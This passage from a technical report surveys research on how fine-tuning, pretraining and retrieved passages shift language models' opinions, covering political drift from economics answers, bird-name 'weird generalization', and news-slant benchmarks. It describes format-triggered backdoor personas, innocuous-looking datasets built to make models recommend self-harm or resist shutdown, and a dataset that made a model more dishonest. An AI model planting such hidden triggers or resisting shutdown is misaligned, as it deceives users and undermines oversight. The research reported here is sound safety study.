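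Mendes and colleagues used DAIL to train a 7-billion-parameter model on 417 contest problems with solutions from an online community. On newer problems from the same contest, the model's chance of solving a problem at least once in 128 attempts rose from 51.7% to 63.3%, but its accuracy on a single attempt fell from 9.8% to 8.8%. DAIL therefore increased the range of problems the model could sometimes solve without making it more reliable. A weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B, did not improve on a harder test, and the 7-billion-parameter model's overall score on a healthcare benchmark didn't change.

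Curated solutions again introduced some contamination. Fifteen problems in another test appeared to share a source with training problems, although excluding these problems did not significantly change the result.

DAIL would be a risky way to use the daughter's essay. The student model would be given only the question, so if the expanded answer mentioned Parkinson's, the model would be trained to produce a detail that wasn't in its prompt. This resembles the hidden-code condition in OpenAI's experiment. DAIL also trains on a small dataset several times, which increases the risk of memorisation.

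The rewriting suits essays less well than proofs. A mathematician can check whether a model has filled a gap in a proof correctly, but if the daughter doesn't explain why safety outweighed her promise, the model may invent a reason she never had. The developer would then be training on a human's conclusion supported by a model's reasoning.

### Keeping material in a store or training it in

A model that has learned from the essays can answer without a search, which makes the system simpler and keeps prompts short. It can also combine patterns from thousands of essays, rather than just the few that a retriever supplies. But if the neighbour asks the developer to remove all trace of the debts, the only sure way is to retrain the model.

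With a retrieval store, the developer can delete an essay, correct a mistake in it or show users which passage the system retrieved. The retriever may miss the best essay, though, and the store can leak private text. A citation shows what the model received, but the answer may still have come from the model's weights.

Deletion works best when developers design for it from the start. Limited memory language models learn to look facts up in an external database during pretraining, and their training loss excludes those facts. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025) reports that deleting database entries made such a model forget the chosen facts without harming its other abilities. *Co-LMLM* (2026) found much the same with a newer version, and also found that trying to remove facts by changing the weights damaged performance.

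Deleting an entry doesn't always remove the answer. In *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, Raeesi and Roed (2026) changed only the database, not the model. After they deleted a fact and switched retrieval off, the model rarely gave the deleted answer. With retrieval on, the model still gave the deleted answer in 0.7% of cases with the released database and 13.6% with the most adversarial version, mainly because the retriever found closely related entries. Deleting the daughter's essay from the archive would not help if her brother had written one about the same illness.

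These results don't apply to RARE or RA-RFT, which fine-tune models that have already been through ordinary pretraining. With those methods, deleting an essay from the store fully removes its influence only if the essay was never used in training.

The experiments with CRAFT, RARE, RA-RFT and DAIL mostly compare accuracy on tasks with agreed answers. They don't establish that any of these methods protects private details or leaves a model's opinions unchanged. To test this directly, a developer could plant invented details in a few hundred essays, train a copy of one model on them with each method, and train a control copy without those essays. The developer could then empty the store, ask the models for the details, and compare their answers to questions about unrelated moral issues. Until someone runs such a test, the cautious choice is to keep essays with private details out of training,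 and to put them in a store only if the developer can control who searches it.

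## Testing whether training has changed the model's opinions

Fine-tuning a model on essays about care homes may also change its answers about taxes. A developer can check this by questioning the model before and after training, but must first decide what counts as a model's opinion.

### What counts as an opinion

A model's opinion is best treated as the side its answers tend to favour when someone asks it the same question many times in different wordings. This definition doesn't require the model to believe anything, and it excludes any preference that disappears when two answer options swap places.

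Researchers measure a model's opinions in two ways. In a forced-choice test, the model picks one of the listed answers and a program counts the picks. In an open test, the model writes freely and a judge, usually another language model, scores how far the text leans to one side.

Forced-choice questions and open-ended questions can give different results. Suppose a model writes four paragraphs on whether to break a promise to a parent, gives both sides equal space and adds one sentence in favour of breaking it. A judge would probably score that answer as close to neutral. The same model might pick "break the promise" 95 times out of 100 when forced to choose. The forced choice shows which side the model favours but exaggerates how strongly, while the open answer also reflects how much the model hedges. Training can change one result without changing the other.

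### Setting up a fair comparison

The basic test is to ask the model the same questions before and after training, with the same settings, and collect several answers to each. The test also needs many wordings of each question. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) examined models fine-tuned on eight ordinary datasets for tasks such as summarisation. Both the fine-tuning and the wording of the prompt significantly changed scores on political questionnaires, and the measured effect of fine-tuning depended on the wording. Testing the effect of rewording on factual questions alone isn't enough, because *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) found that the same kinds of rewording affect factual and belief-style questions differently.

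Most of the questions should be about subjects the training set never mentions. If a model trained on essays about care homes gives new answers about care homes, it may only have learned what the developer meant to teach. Testing in other languages is also worthwhile. In *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025), training two small models towards the left or the right shifted their opinions in all five languages tested.

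The developer also needs a control run on text with the same subjects, length and style but balanced opinions. Otherwise the developer could attribute a change to the authors' views when any fine-tuning would have caused it. Questions with no political or moral content, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, provide another check, because a real change of opinion should barely affect the answers. Several judges should score the open-ended answers, since any one judge may be biased.

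### From economics to crime

In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) ran most of these checks. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, on sets of 50 to 200 questions and answers, with four passes over each set. For the main experiment they wrote 200 technical economics questions, such as what determines the best tax base. Claude Opus 4 answered each question three times, once from the perspective of a right-leaning school of economics, once from that of a left-leaning school, and once as a balanced textbook would. The researchers told it to write dry academic prose and not to mention parties, politicians or culture-war topics. They reviewed every answer, and all the sets passed OpenAI's moderation check.

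GPT-4.1 then judged the models' open answers on other subjects, from 0 (strongly right-leaning) to 1 (strongly left-leaning), with 0.5 as neutral. For a question p on a subject k, the shift is

Δ_k(p) = s̄_k(p, fine-tuned model) − s̄_k(p, original model)

where s̄ is the average score over repeated answers. Suppose the question is whether a city should close a street to cars. The original model's five answers score 0.60, 0.65, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.60, which average 0.63. The fine-tuned model's answers score 0.50, 0.45, 0.50, 0.55 and 0.45, which average 0.49. The shift is 0.49 − 0.63 = −0.14, where the minus sign means a move to the right. Averaging over all the questions on a subject gives that subject's shift. The researchers use "breadth" for the range of subjects on which the shift differs significantly from zero.

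| Subject of the test questions | Right-leaning economics | Balanced economics | Left-leaning economics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice | −0.32 | −0.11 | +0.20 |
| Environment | −0.25 | −0.10 | +0.17 |
| Cultural taste | −0.13 | −0.02 | +0.20 |
| Average of ten subjects | −0.20 | −0.05 | +0.20 |
| Hobbies and practical skills | −0.02 | 0.00 | +0.05 |

Both slanted sets shifted the model's answers in the expected direction on all ten subjects. They also shifted its answers to everyday questions about shopping and work. The last row, the check for a change with no political content, stayed close to zero.

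The balanced set also moved the model to the right. Graham and colleagues conclude that even balanced economics has right-leaning implications relative to the original model. A simpler explanation may be that balanced answers taught the model to be more even-handed. The original model averaged about 0.58, slightly left of neutral, so training that made it neutral would shift its score by −0.08. Under either explanation, the balanced run is a better baseline for measuring the effect of the slant. Relative to that baseline, the right-leaning set moved the model by 0.15 and the left-leaning set by 0.25.

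The control changes the conclusion on one outside questionnaire, the Political Compass Test, which scores economic views from −10 (left) to 10 (right). The original model scored −8.38, the model trained on right-leaning economics scored −4.00, and the control, trained on balanced economics, scored −3.50. The control moved slightly further right, so these scores are no evidence that the right-leaning slant added to the shift. But a model trained on the same right-leaning answers rewritten in a chatbot's usual style scored +1.38, so the slant may have mattered there.

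### Option order and the choice of judge

Graham and colleagues also turned the open questions into 159 choices between a right-leaning and a left-leaning answer. They originally listed the right-leaning answer first every time, then repeated the test in both orders. These are the shares of left-leaning picks:

| Training set | Right-leaning option first | Left-leaning option first | Shift, averaged over both orders |
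|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 78% | – |
| Right-leaning economics | 23% | 62% | −27 points |
| Balanced economics | 61% | 58% | −10 points |
| Left-leaning economics | 84% | 87% | +16 points |

If the options were shown only in their original order, the right-leaning set would seem to have moved the model by 38 points and the balanced set not at all. Training on the right-leaning set also made the model more sensitive to order. Reversing the options changed its majority choice on 40% of the items, up from 18% before training.

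The choice of judge made less difference. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash rescored the open answers, and their scores matched GPT-4.1's on the direction of at least 97% of the significant shifts. The size of the shifts varied more. Across the four judges, the right-leaning set's average shift ranged from −0.14 to −0.21 and the left-leaning set's from +0.15 to +0.24, so it isn't safe to say which set had the stronger effect.

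The Pew survey questions that Santurkar and colleagues used can be scored without a judge. Graham and colleagues used the normalised Wasserstein distance to measure how much closer each model's answers were to those of Democrats than to those of Republicans. The left-leaning model scored +0.072, the original +0.047, the balanced one +0.034 and the right-leaning one +0.008. The order is the same as in the open test, though the differences are small.

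### Extreme answers, tone and taste in music

The most alarming results come from two sets of 85 prompts designed to draw out extreme right-wing and left-wing views. A judge scored each answer from 0 (no extreme content) to 1.

| Training set | Right-wing prompts | Left-wing prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Right-leaning economics | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Balanced economics | 0.28 | 0.22 |
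| Left-leaning economics | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Right-leaning taste in music | 0.65 | 0.30 |

Some models trained on right-leaning economics endorsed false claims about race and intelligence, and the one trained on left-leaning economics argued that redistributing power usually takes violence or a credible threat of it. But the balanced set raised the score on right-wing prompts as much as the right-leaning set, and right-leaning training also made answers to left-wing prompts more extreme. Part of the increase therefore probably comes from a general loss of caution, which other researchers have found after many kinds of fine-tuning. When Graham and colleagues repeated the right-wing test with five answers per prompt, however, right-leaning training produced a higher score than balanced training (0.40 against 0.29; the original model scored 0.14).

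The music set had 100 short answers that favoured country music over pop and hip-hop. Training on it moved the model's answers by −0.30 on crime and −0.31 on the environment. Some of the training answers expressed more than musical taste. One recommended songs with "lyrics that aren't filthy" for children, which hints at a wider outlook.

Three other sets imitate ordinary business uses. Training on 62 practical finance questions, answered from either the left or the right, had about three quarters of the effect of the academic economics. Fifty answers on workplace policy moved the model left about 90% as far as left-leaning economics had. The researchers describe the slant in these sets as incidental to the task, but the workplace answers include open arguments, such as that compulsory office attendance is unfair to carers and disabled staff, so a careful reader could have noticed the slant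 before training.

Tone matters as well as content. Rewriting the right-leaning economics answers in a chatbot's usual style, with every argument kept, reduced their average effect from −0.20 to −0.13. In another set, accurate food-safety advice in the voice of a wellness magazine lowered the model's score for challenging users with dangerous delusions from 0.74 to 0.58. A developer who checks only the facts in a set of essays would miss an effect like this.

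### Prompting as a preview

It would be much cheaper to predict these shifts than to train a model and find them. Graham and colleagues put five training examples in the original model's prompt, told it to keep the same style and values on all topics, and measured its shift too. They define amplification as the extra shift from training:

amplification = Δ_k(fine-tuned model) − Δ_k(prompted model)

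| Training set and subject | Fine-tuned | Prompted | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning, criminal justice | −0.31 | +0.11 | −0.42 |
| Right-leaning, environment | −0.22 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Right-leaning, average of ten subjects | −0.20 | −0.01 | −0.19 |
| Left-leaning, criminal justice | +0.18 | +0.19 | 0.00 |
| Left-leaning, average of ten subjects | +0.20 | +0.15 | +0.04 |

The averages here are calculated from the published figures, which come from a separate set of answers and so differ slightly from those above.

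The paper recommends prompting as a quick way to preview the direction in which training will move a model. This worked for the left-leaning set, where five examples in the prompt produced most of the shift. With the right-leaning set, the prompted model barely moved on average and moved in the wrong direction on crime, so a developer who relied on the preview would have missed the problem.

The comparison is also uneven, because the fine-tuned model was trained on 200 examples four times and the prompted one was given five. More examples in the prompt might close some of the gap. Berczi, Kim and colleagues report in *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* that about ten harmless facts from Hitler's biography in the prompt were enough to make Llama 3.3 70B identify as Hitler, without further training.

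### Dilution and a second model

Developers often mix specialised examples with general ones, which might dilute a slant. Graham and colleagues added 200 ordinary requests about programming and everyday tasks to each set of 200 economics answers. The left-leaning set's average shift halved, from +0.20 to +0.10, but remained significant on all ten subjects. The right-leaning set's average shift shrank almost to zero (−0.02) and remained significant on only two. The researchers suggest that dilution has more effect when the slant opposes the original model's left-leaning views.

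They also repeated the experiments on Gemma-3 12B, an open model from Google, and describe the results as consistent in direction but smaller. That description overstates the right-leaning result, because on the open test the right-leaning slant had no visible effect of its own on Gemma. Left-leaning economics moved the model by +0.087 and right-leaning economics by −0.039, but balanced economics moved it further right, by −0.060, and even plain scientific advice on food safety moved it by −0.032.

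Gemma's forced-choice results shifted by −18 points after training on right-leaning economics, −6.5 after balanced material and +7 after left-leaning material, which is the expected ranking. No reversal of the answer options is reported for Gemma, though, and in the GPT-4.1 experiment keeping the options in a fixed order had inflated the right-leaning shift. The second model therefore provides stronger support for the left-leaning effect than for the right-leaning one.

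### Published answers from think tanks

Language models wrote the training answers in all of those experiments. The closest test of real curated material is by Graham and colleagues, who collected questions and answers that think tanks had published on their websites for their own purposes. The right-leaning set has 147 items from the Tax Foundation, the Heritage Foundation and the Cato Institute, mostly on tax and economic policy. The left-leaning set has 92 from the Economic Policy Institute and the Center for American Progress, on gun policy, immigration and the minimum wage.

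The researchers kept the answers word for word and did not use a language model to write or paraphrase anything. They used fixed templates to turn glossary entries into questions. A moderation filter removed four items, and the researchers removed questions that made no sense out of context.

| Subject | Original score | After right-leaning set | After left-leaning set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | 0.63 | −0.14 | +0.03 |
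| Criminal justice | 0.65 | −0.08 | +0.10 |
| Non-Western politics | 0.55 | −0.05 | +0.17 |
| Health and medicine | 0.58 | −0.05 | +0.14 |
| Cultural taste | 0.54 | −0.05 | +0.11 |
| Average of ten subjects | 0.58 | −0.07 | +0.11 |
| Hobbies and practical skills | 0.51 | −0.02 | +0.01 |

Both sets moved the model in the expected direction on all ten subjects. The fall on the environment, from 0.63 to 0.49, is the same size as in the street-closure example. But the right-leaning set left the model at an average of 0.51, almost exactly neutral, and its shift was only slightly larger than the −0.05 from balanced economics. There was no balanced set of think-tank answers to compare it with. The right-leaning text may have given the model right-leaning views or just taught it to write like a neutral policy explainer.

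That explanation fits the left-leaning set less well, because it moved the average from 0.58 to 0.69, further from neutral. But some of the set's questions were about criminal justice, so that subject wasn't entirely new to the model.

The model's answers to the extreme prompts are evidence against a harmless move to the centre. Before training, 0.4% of answers scored 0.7 or more for extremity. That rose to 24.7% after training on the right-leaning set and 5.1% after training on the left-leaning set. Under the scoring guide, an answer is fairly extreme if it treats bigotry as one of two reasonable sides, so some of these answers may have been even-handed where they shouldn't have been. That would still be a serious fault in a model trained on policy explainers.

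Graham and colleagues trained one model on each set, and the sets differ in size and subject. They take the result to show that the effect doesn't require machine-written text, which the evidence supports. They don't treat it as a measure of how large the effect is. How far the result applies to personal essays is unknown. Think tanks write to promote policies, so their views may be more consistent and easier for a model to pick up than those of thousands of people describing family problems.

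### Old bird names

The think-tank answers were about politics, but training on bird names also changed a model's behavior broadly. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 examples for three passes. Each prompt asked for a bird species, and each answer was a name that people used in the 19th century but no longer use. Afterwards the model behaved in other conversations as if it were living in the 19th century. It gave the number of US states as 38 and described the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

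In a similar experiment, training on the old German names of cities now in Poland and Czechia made the model behave as if it were in Germany between the 1920s and the 1940s. In another, training the model to name only Israeli dishes when asked for a dish led it to give partisan pro-Israel answers to political questions. That result is the closest of the three to a change of opinion.

Betley and colleagues suggest that training favours whatever kind of author would most plausibly have written the answers. They put this in terms of Bayes' rule, which compares two hypotheses, H₁ and H₂, in the light of some data:

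P(H₁ | data) / P(H₂ | data) = [P(data | H₁) / P(data | H₂)] × [P(H₁) / P(H₂)]

Suppose a 19th-century author would give an outdated name half the time and a modern assistant 1% of the time. Each example of an outdated name then multiplies the odds in favour of the 19th-century author by 50, and five examples multiply them by more than 300 million. Even if a 19th-century author seemed very unlikely at the start, 208 examples would be far more than enough to outweigh that.

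This doesn't explain why the change spreads. An assistant that is modern except when it names birds would give the same training answers as one that acts like a 19th-century author on every topic, so the first ratio would be 1 and only the starting odds could favour one over the other. Betley and colleagues suggest that those odds favour the general version. The model's pretraining text includes many 19th-century authors, and presumably no one who writes like one only when asked about birds. The bird-only version may also require a larger change to the weights. Earlier work on models trained to give bad medical advice found that the narrow version of the behaviour needed a larger change than the broad one.

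The same reasoning fits the economics results. An author who always prefers market solutions is more likely to be right-leaning, and the model has already learned what such authors tend to think about crime. Graham and colleagues say they don't know the mechanism, but observe that their models seem to adopt specific personas instead of becoming uniformly right-wing. For instance, a model trained on the opinions of a snobbish lover of classical music moved left on the environment but gave an answer hostile to transgender people.

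Betley and colleagues offer this explanation after the fact and say they have no general theory for predicting such effects. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B to support coastal sports teams and another to support southern ones, then asked each nine political questions chosen in advance. Some answers differed greatly from the original model's, but Terry found no clear reason for the particular changes.

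### Predicting the change from the data

Reading the training set is not a reliable safeguard. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, built an automatic search for datasets that look ordinary but produce an unrelated behaviour, such as recommending self-harm or resisting shutdown. The search found 6,575 such datasets, and many had the same effect on models from other families. Most of the search methods produced datasets of about 150 examples. On a sample of 64 datasets, machine-learning researchers correctly predicted a side effect in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing and 86% for a leading language model.

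The search selected datasets for being surprising, so these figures don't measure how often ordinary curated material has side effects. Side effects do occur by accident, though. Ye and colleagues cite a business-skills dataset that Anthropic used to train Claude Opus 4.7 and later found had made the model more dishonest.

Such changes spread somewhat predictably. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) studied models that became broadly harmful after training on narrow bad examples. It compared the original model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while reading) for each test prompt with the average for the training prompts. The further a prompt was from the training data, the less harmful the trained model's answer tended to be (average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 settings). *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) likewise found that how often a trained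 persona appeared within the training subject predicted how often it appeared elsewhere, though the relationship varied between model families.

A developer can use this to choose test questions that vary in how closely they relate to the training material. Testing only the most closely related ones would be risky, since neither result rules out a strong effect on more distant questions, and the bird names show how far such an effect can reach.

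A test can also miss a change because its questions are in the wrong format. In another experiment, Betley and colleagues trained a model on harmless facts that matched Hitler's biography. They put these facts in a distinctive format and mixed them with ordinary examples, which made up 97% of the training set. The model adopted the Hitler persona only when a question used that format. A model that learns opinions from essays may likewise express them mainly when asked for an essay.

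### Stories about AI in pretraining

Fine-tuning comes last and can change a finished model quickly. Whether pretraining text has a lasting effect on a model's outlook is harder to test, because each comparison needs another full training run. Tice and colleagues made such comparisons with their 6.9-billion-parameter models. Besides the version with about 1% added documents about well-behaved AI systems, they trained one with about 1% added documents about AI systems that misbehave. For a third, they removed 9.3% of the pretraining text by filtering out most discussion of AI, along with text about hostile fictional machines such as HAL 9000. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option before any fine-tuning.

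| Pretraining text | Questions with matching documents | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The team generated the added documents from the test questions, so a model could have learned how those particular stories end, much as it could from semantic duplicates. The results on the held-out questions partly address this concern, because the positive documents helped almost as much there, even though those questions came from textbooks and had no matching documents.

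The two sets of questions are still similar. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both, each question offers one responsible and one tempting option, and all concern the same kind of high-stakes decision by an AI. A model that had learned that the AI in such stories does the responsible thing would do well on both sets. The drop to 6% rules out memorised answers to individual questions, but the model may have learned a lesson that applies only to this type of question.

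The objection is stronger for the negative documents, which raised misaligned choices by six points on the matched questions and not at all on the held-out ones. The filtered model is better evidence that ordinary writing about AI does harm, because it improved on both sets without any matching documents. But the filter also removed favourable discussion of AI, and a model trained on little text about AI may not have learned why avoiding shutdown would be tempting. The team had the resources for only one training run per version, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

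The positive documents' advantage survived later fine-tuning, but the model trained on documents about misbehaving AI then chose misaligned options less often than the unfiltered model. The researchers suggest that exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. The positive documents did not stop models from becoming broadly misaligned when later training used bad examples from a narrow area.

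### When later training disagrees

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) goes further, proposing to add first-person reflections on values to about 10% of pretraining documents because values learned from the start may last longer. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) give reasons for caution in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They used models of up to 110 billion parameters and an invented job of choosing ships and crews for trading runs. They midtrained one model on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, then taught it the job with 8,192 examples in which the choice that followed the charter was also the most profitable.

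When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that put profit ahead of the charter reduced that rate to 13%. The reverse experiment, with a model that had read about profit-seeking dispatchers, gave a smaller drop, from 92% to 46%.

In conversation, the 90% model and the 13% model both described the charter and endorsed it about equally often. A questionnaire about their values would have shown no difference between them, so an opinion test should ask the model to make decisions as well as say what it thinks.

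Midtraining also helped less than hoped with rules that the later examples never demonstrated. The charter had seven rules, and the examples covered five. Midtraining on text about the charter raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in the larger model and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one.

These results are compatible with Tice and colleagues' finding, because the later training in that study covered other kinds of safety and didn't contradict the added documents, but here a few examples did. The job is artificial, and a rule about ships may be easier to override than a broad disposition. Still, the 164 examples are a serious warning for a developer who hopes that good human writing in midtraining will settle a model's values, because a small fine-tuning set with a different slant could undo the effect.

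### Testing the archive

None of the experiments in this report used ordinary people's essays about moral problems, so the developer of the invented archive would have to test its effect directly. The developer would train one copy of the model on the archive as it stands. A control copy would train on essays about the same dilemmas, chosen to be similar in style and evenly split between the two sides of each dilemma. A third copy would train on the archive reweighted for education, to show whether the surplus of graduates affects the model's opinions.

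The number of questions limits how small a shift the test can detect. For a set of n questions, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × (standard deviation of the shifts) / √n

In the Gemma experiment, the shifts from right-leaning economics had a standard deviation of about 0.18, judging from the published confidence interval. With 400 questions, the margin of error is 0.018. With 40 questions on one subject, it is 0.056, and it could reach 0.08 for the difference between two trained copies. The test could therefore detect a general drift as large as the one the think-tank answers caused, but could easily miss a drift confined to one subject.

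The margin accounts only for variation from the choice of questions. Two training runs on the same essays can also produce different results. In one of Betley and colleagues' other experiments, some runs learned a hidden pattern and others didn't, though only the random seed differed. The developer should train each copy several times with different seeds and compare the spread among those runs with the difference between the archive and the control.

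A left–right scale would also miss much of what a model could learn from these essays. The model might start to favour family loyalty over honesty, or to assume that its user can afford a private carer, and still score 0.5 on every political question. Graham and colleagues acknowledge that their method detects only the shifts they thought to look for. Before settling on the scales, someone should read a few hundred pairs of before-and-after answers without knowing which is which, and write down what seems to have changed.

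## Testing whether retrieved passages slant the answers

Retrieved passages can slant an answer without changing the model's weights, even when every statement in them is true. Three news articles might contain 40 facts, while a 90-word answer has room for about 20, so the model has to leave some out. Its selection determines whose account of the event the reader gets. Checking the answer for errors won't reveal this slant, and opinion-aware retrieval can't rule it out, because that method affects only which passages the model receives.

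### Following facts into the answer

*Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?* (Lai, Zou and colleagues, 2026) traced individual facts from news articles into answers. Its benchmark, PoliFrameQA, has 1,907 questions about US political news. Each question comes with three articles on the same event, from a left-leaning, a centre and a right-leaning outlet. The labels are AllSides ratings of the outlets' political leanings, in which "centre" doesn't mean neutral. The researchers kept a question only if each article alone was enough to answer it, so no model had to rely on one side.

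GPT-4o mini answered each question three times, using one article each time. Another model split these reference answers into about 71,400 short statements, and an automatic system sorted them:

| Kind of fact | Number | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | 47,000 | More than one side's answer includes it |
| Neutral | 19,200 | Only one side's answer includes it, and it is merely informative |
| Slanted | 5,200 | Only one side's answer includes it, and it could sway the reader |

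When people labelled a sample, all of them judged "Rod Blagojevich undermined democracy" to be slanted, and none of them judged "Netanyahu is 70 years old" to be slanted. The first statement is closer to a judgement than a fact, so the slanted group contains both loaded judgements and accurate details that an outlet chose to include.

The model under test receives the question with all three articles. Lai and colleagues then score its answer in three ways:

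Coverage = shared and neutral facts in the answer / all shared and neutral facts
BiasRatio = slanted facts in the answer / all facts in the answer
SBias(k) = side k's slanted facts in the answer / all of side k's slanted facts

Coverage counts a fact once, even if several articles contain it. SBias gives a separate score for each stance (left, centre and right).

Suppose three invented articles report that a council is closing a care home. They contain eight shared and neutral facts. The left-leaning article adds two slanted ones, that the council has just refurbished its own offices and that its leader's brother owns the land next door. The right-leaning article also adds two, that the staff went on strike last year and that the manager earns more than the council's chief executive. The centre article adds none. A model answers:

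"The council voted to close the home, which has 40 residents. It will shut in March. Inspectors found damp in nine rooms. Staff went on strike last year, and the manager earns more than the council's chief executive."

The first four of this answer's six facts are shared or neutral. Coverage is 4/8 = 0.5 and BiasRatio is 2/6 = 0.33. SBias is 0/2 = 0 for the left and 2/2 = 1 for the right, and the centre gets no score because it had no slanted facts to reproduce. Replacing the last sentence with the left-leaning article's two details would swap the left and right scores but leave Coverage and BiasRatio unchanged. Adding six unslanted facts from elsewhere would halve BiasRatio to 0.17, but the reader would still learn about the strike and not the brother's land.

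### What the models passed on

| Model | Coverage | BiasRatio | SBias, left | SBias, centre | SBias, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 58.7% | 11.3% | 62.0% | 65.6% | 67.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | 47.6% | 7.6% | 55.2% | 56.5% | 59.6% |
| Qwen2 7B | 56.5% | 10.2% | 60.2% | 60.3% | 61.2% |
| TxGemma 9B | 54.2% | 10.8% | 48.7% | 48.5% | 51.2% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 54.6% | 10.9% | 56.5% | 52.4% | 54.2% |

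GPT-4o mini has an advantage because it also wrote the reference answers, so Lai and colleagues leave it out of their rankings.

All five models reproduced slanted facts in their answers. The paper also says the models selectively amplify slant, but its figures support this less well. Qwen2 and DeepSeek reproduced slanted facts about as often as other facts, Llama 2 did so more often, and TxGemma somewhat less often.

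The evidence that models favour one side is also weak. The other four models reproduced right-leaning slant more often than centre slant, by 0.9 to 3.1 percentage points, but every model's 95% confidence interval for this gap includes zero. When the researchers generated new answers to 100 questions with different random seeds, the gap changed sign for two of the three models they tested. The prompt also gave the left, centre and right articles in a fixed order, so even a reliable gap could be caused by the order of the articles.

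Newer and larger models did no better. On the first 500 questions, BiasRatio stayed between 7.9% and 12.0% for eight Qwen and Llama models of up to 72 billion parameters. The large versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 had higher SBias scores than the small versions on all three measures, by 3 to 13 points. For several newer models, the centre article's slant was the most likely to appear in the answer. The results may not apply to today's strongest models, which are far more capable than these eight.

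### Four attempts at correction

Lai and colleagues tried two instructions and two kinds of training. One instruction explained left, centre and right reporting and asked for balance, and the other briefly asked for neutrality. Both kinds of training used pairs of answers graded for slant. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes the better answer in each pair more likely. The other method trains a reward model on the pairs and then applies reinforcement learning. These are the results for Llama 2 on the 500 questions, with the SBias averages calculated from the published scores:

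| Method | Coverage | BiasRatio | Average SBias |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7% | 7.9% | 53.6% |
| Explanation of the labels | 43.7% | 7.0% | 55.6% |
| Neutrality instruction | 43.7% | 6.7% | 57.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | 40.4% | 6.4% | 62.2% |
| DPO | 22.8% | 2.6% | 60.3% |

DPO cut Qwen2's Coverage even more, from 54.0% to 20.6%. Lai and colleagues conclude that the methods reduced BiasRatio mainly by making the answers shorter, not by filtering out slanted facts. This is plausible for DPO, because it trained the model to favor answers with fewer slanted facts, and the easiest way to produce such answers is to include fewer facts overall.

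However, the DPO scores are hard to reconcile with that explanation. If a shorter answer still contained 60% of the slanted facts, those facts would make up a larger share of it, yet BiasRatio fell by two thirds. The paper similarly attributes Llama 2's low BiasRatio before any correction to a lack of facts, but Llama 2's answers averaged 125 words, compared with 94 for Qwen2. Its answers probably contained many statements that matched no reference fact, which would lower BiasRatio in the same way as the harmless additions to the care-home answer. Coverage clearly fell, though, and none of the methods removed slant while keeping the useful information.

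All these scores also depend on labels that people often disagree about. Five annotators judged each of 594 facts, and their agreement on which were slanted was moderate (a kappa of 0.46). A stricter version of the measure, which allows for most facts being neutral, gives 0.29. The automatic system agreed with the majority about as well as the annotators agreed with one another, but its cutoff was partly a matter of choice. Lowering the cutoff from 0.30 to 0.25 would have labeled 1,731 more facts as slanted, an increase of about a third. The comparisons between models are therefore more reliable than absolute figures, such as 10% of an answer being slanted.

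### When one side has more passages

PoliFrameQA always supplies one article from each side, but Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Factual Yet One-Sided*, changed the mix of sources. They put 210 contested questions to Claude Opus 4.8, with five retrieved passages for each. A judge model scored every answer as supporting (+1), neutral (0) or opposing (−1), and the researchers averaged the scores. They then added documents that argued for only one side to the retrieval store. A language model had written these documents from real sources, and two people who checked 252 of them concluded that the sources supported the claims in every one.

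| What the model received | Supporting documents added | Opposing documents added |
|---|---|---|
| The five top-ranked passages | +0.37 | −0.33 |
| The same passages and a neutrality instruction | +0.26 | −0.29 |
| Two supporting, two opposing and one neutral passage | +0.15 | +0.04 |
| That balanced selection and the instruction | +0.02 | +0.02 |

The score was +0.04 before the additions. On average, fewer than two of the five top-ranked passages were added documents, so a modest imbalance was enough to shift the answers. Balancing the passages helped more than the instruction, presumably because an instruction can't supply arguments missing from the context.

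One-sided answers in opposite directions can still cancel out in these averages, so a developer should also report how many answers take a side.

### Arguments and loaded words

The essays in the invented archive would add arguments and emotive language to the context as well as facts. Kaur (2025), in *Echoes of Agreement*, tested how a single argument affects a model's answers. GPT-4 wrote one argument for and one against each of the 62 statements in the Political Compass Test. Four models rated their agreement with the statements from −2 to +2. Each model answered ten times with paraphrased prompts, first without an argument and then with one.

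Command R's average rating was −0.38 without an argument, +0.39 with a supporting one and −1.04 with an opposing one, so a supporting argument reversed its overall position. Across the models and set-ups, ratings changed by 0.48 to 1.44 points on average. These averages ignore the direction of change, so they include some random variation. Ratings did not always move in the argument's direction. A supporting argument left DeepSeek-R1's average almost unchanged (0.39 before, 0.35 after), and Llama 3.2 moved towards agreement when the prompt included an opposing argument.

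How much the ratings changed also depended on the subject. They changed easily on whether punishment should matter more than rehabilitation, but hardly at all on whether one's own race is superior. The models are old, and the prompt required the "correct opinion" however controversial the topic, which may have produced firmer positions than users would normally see.

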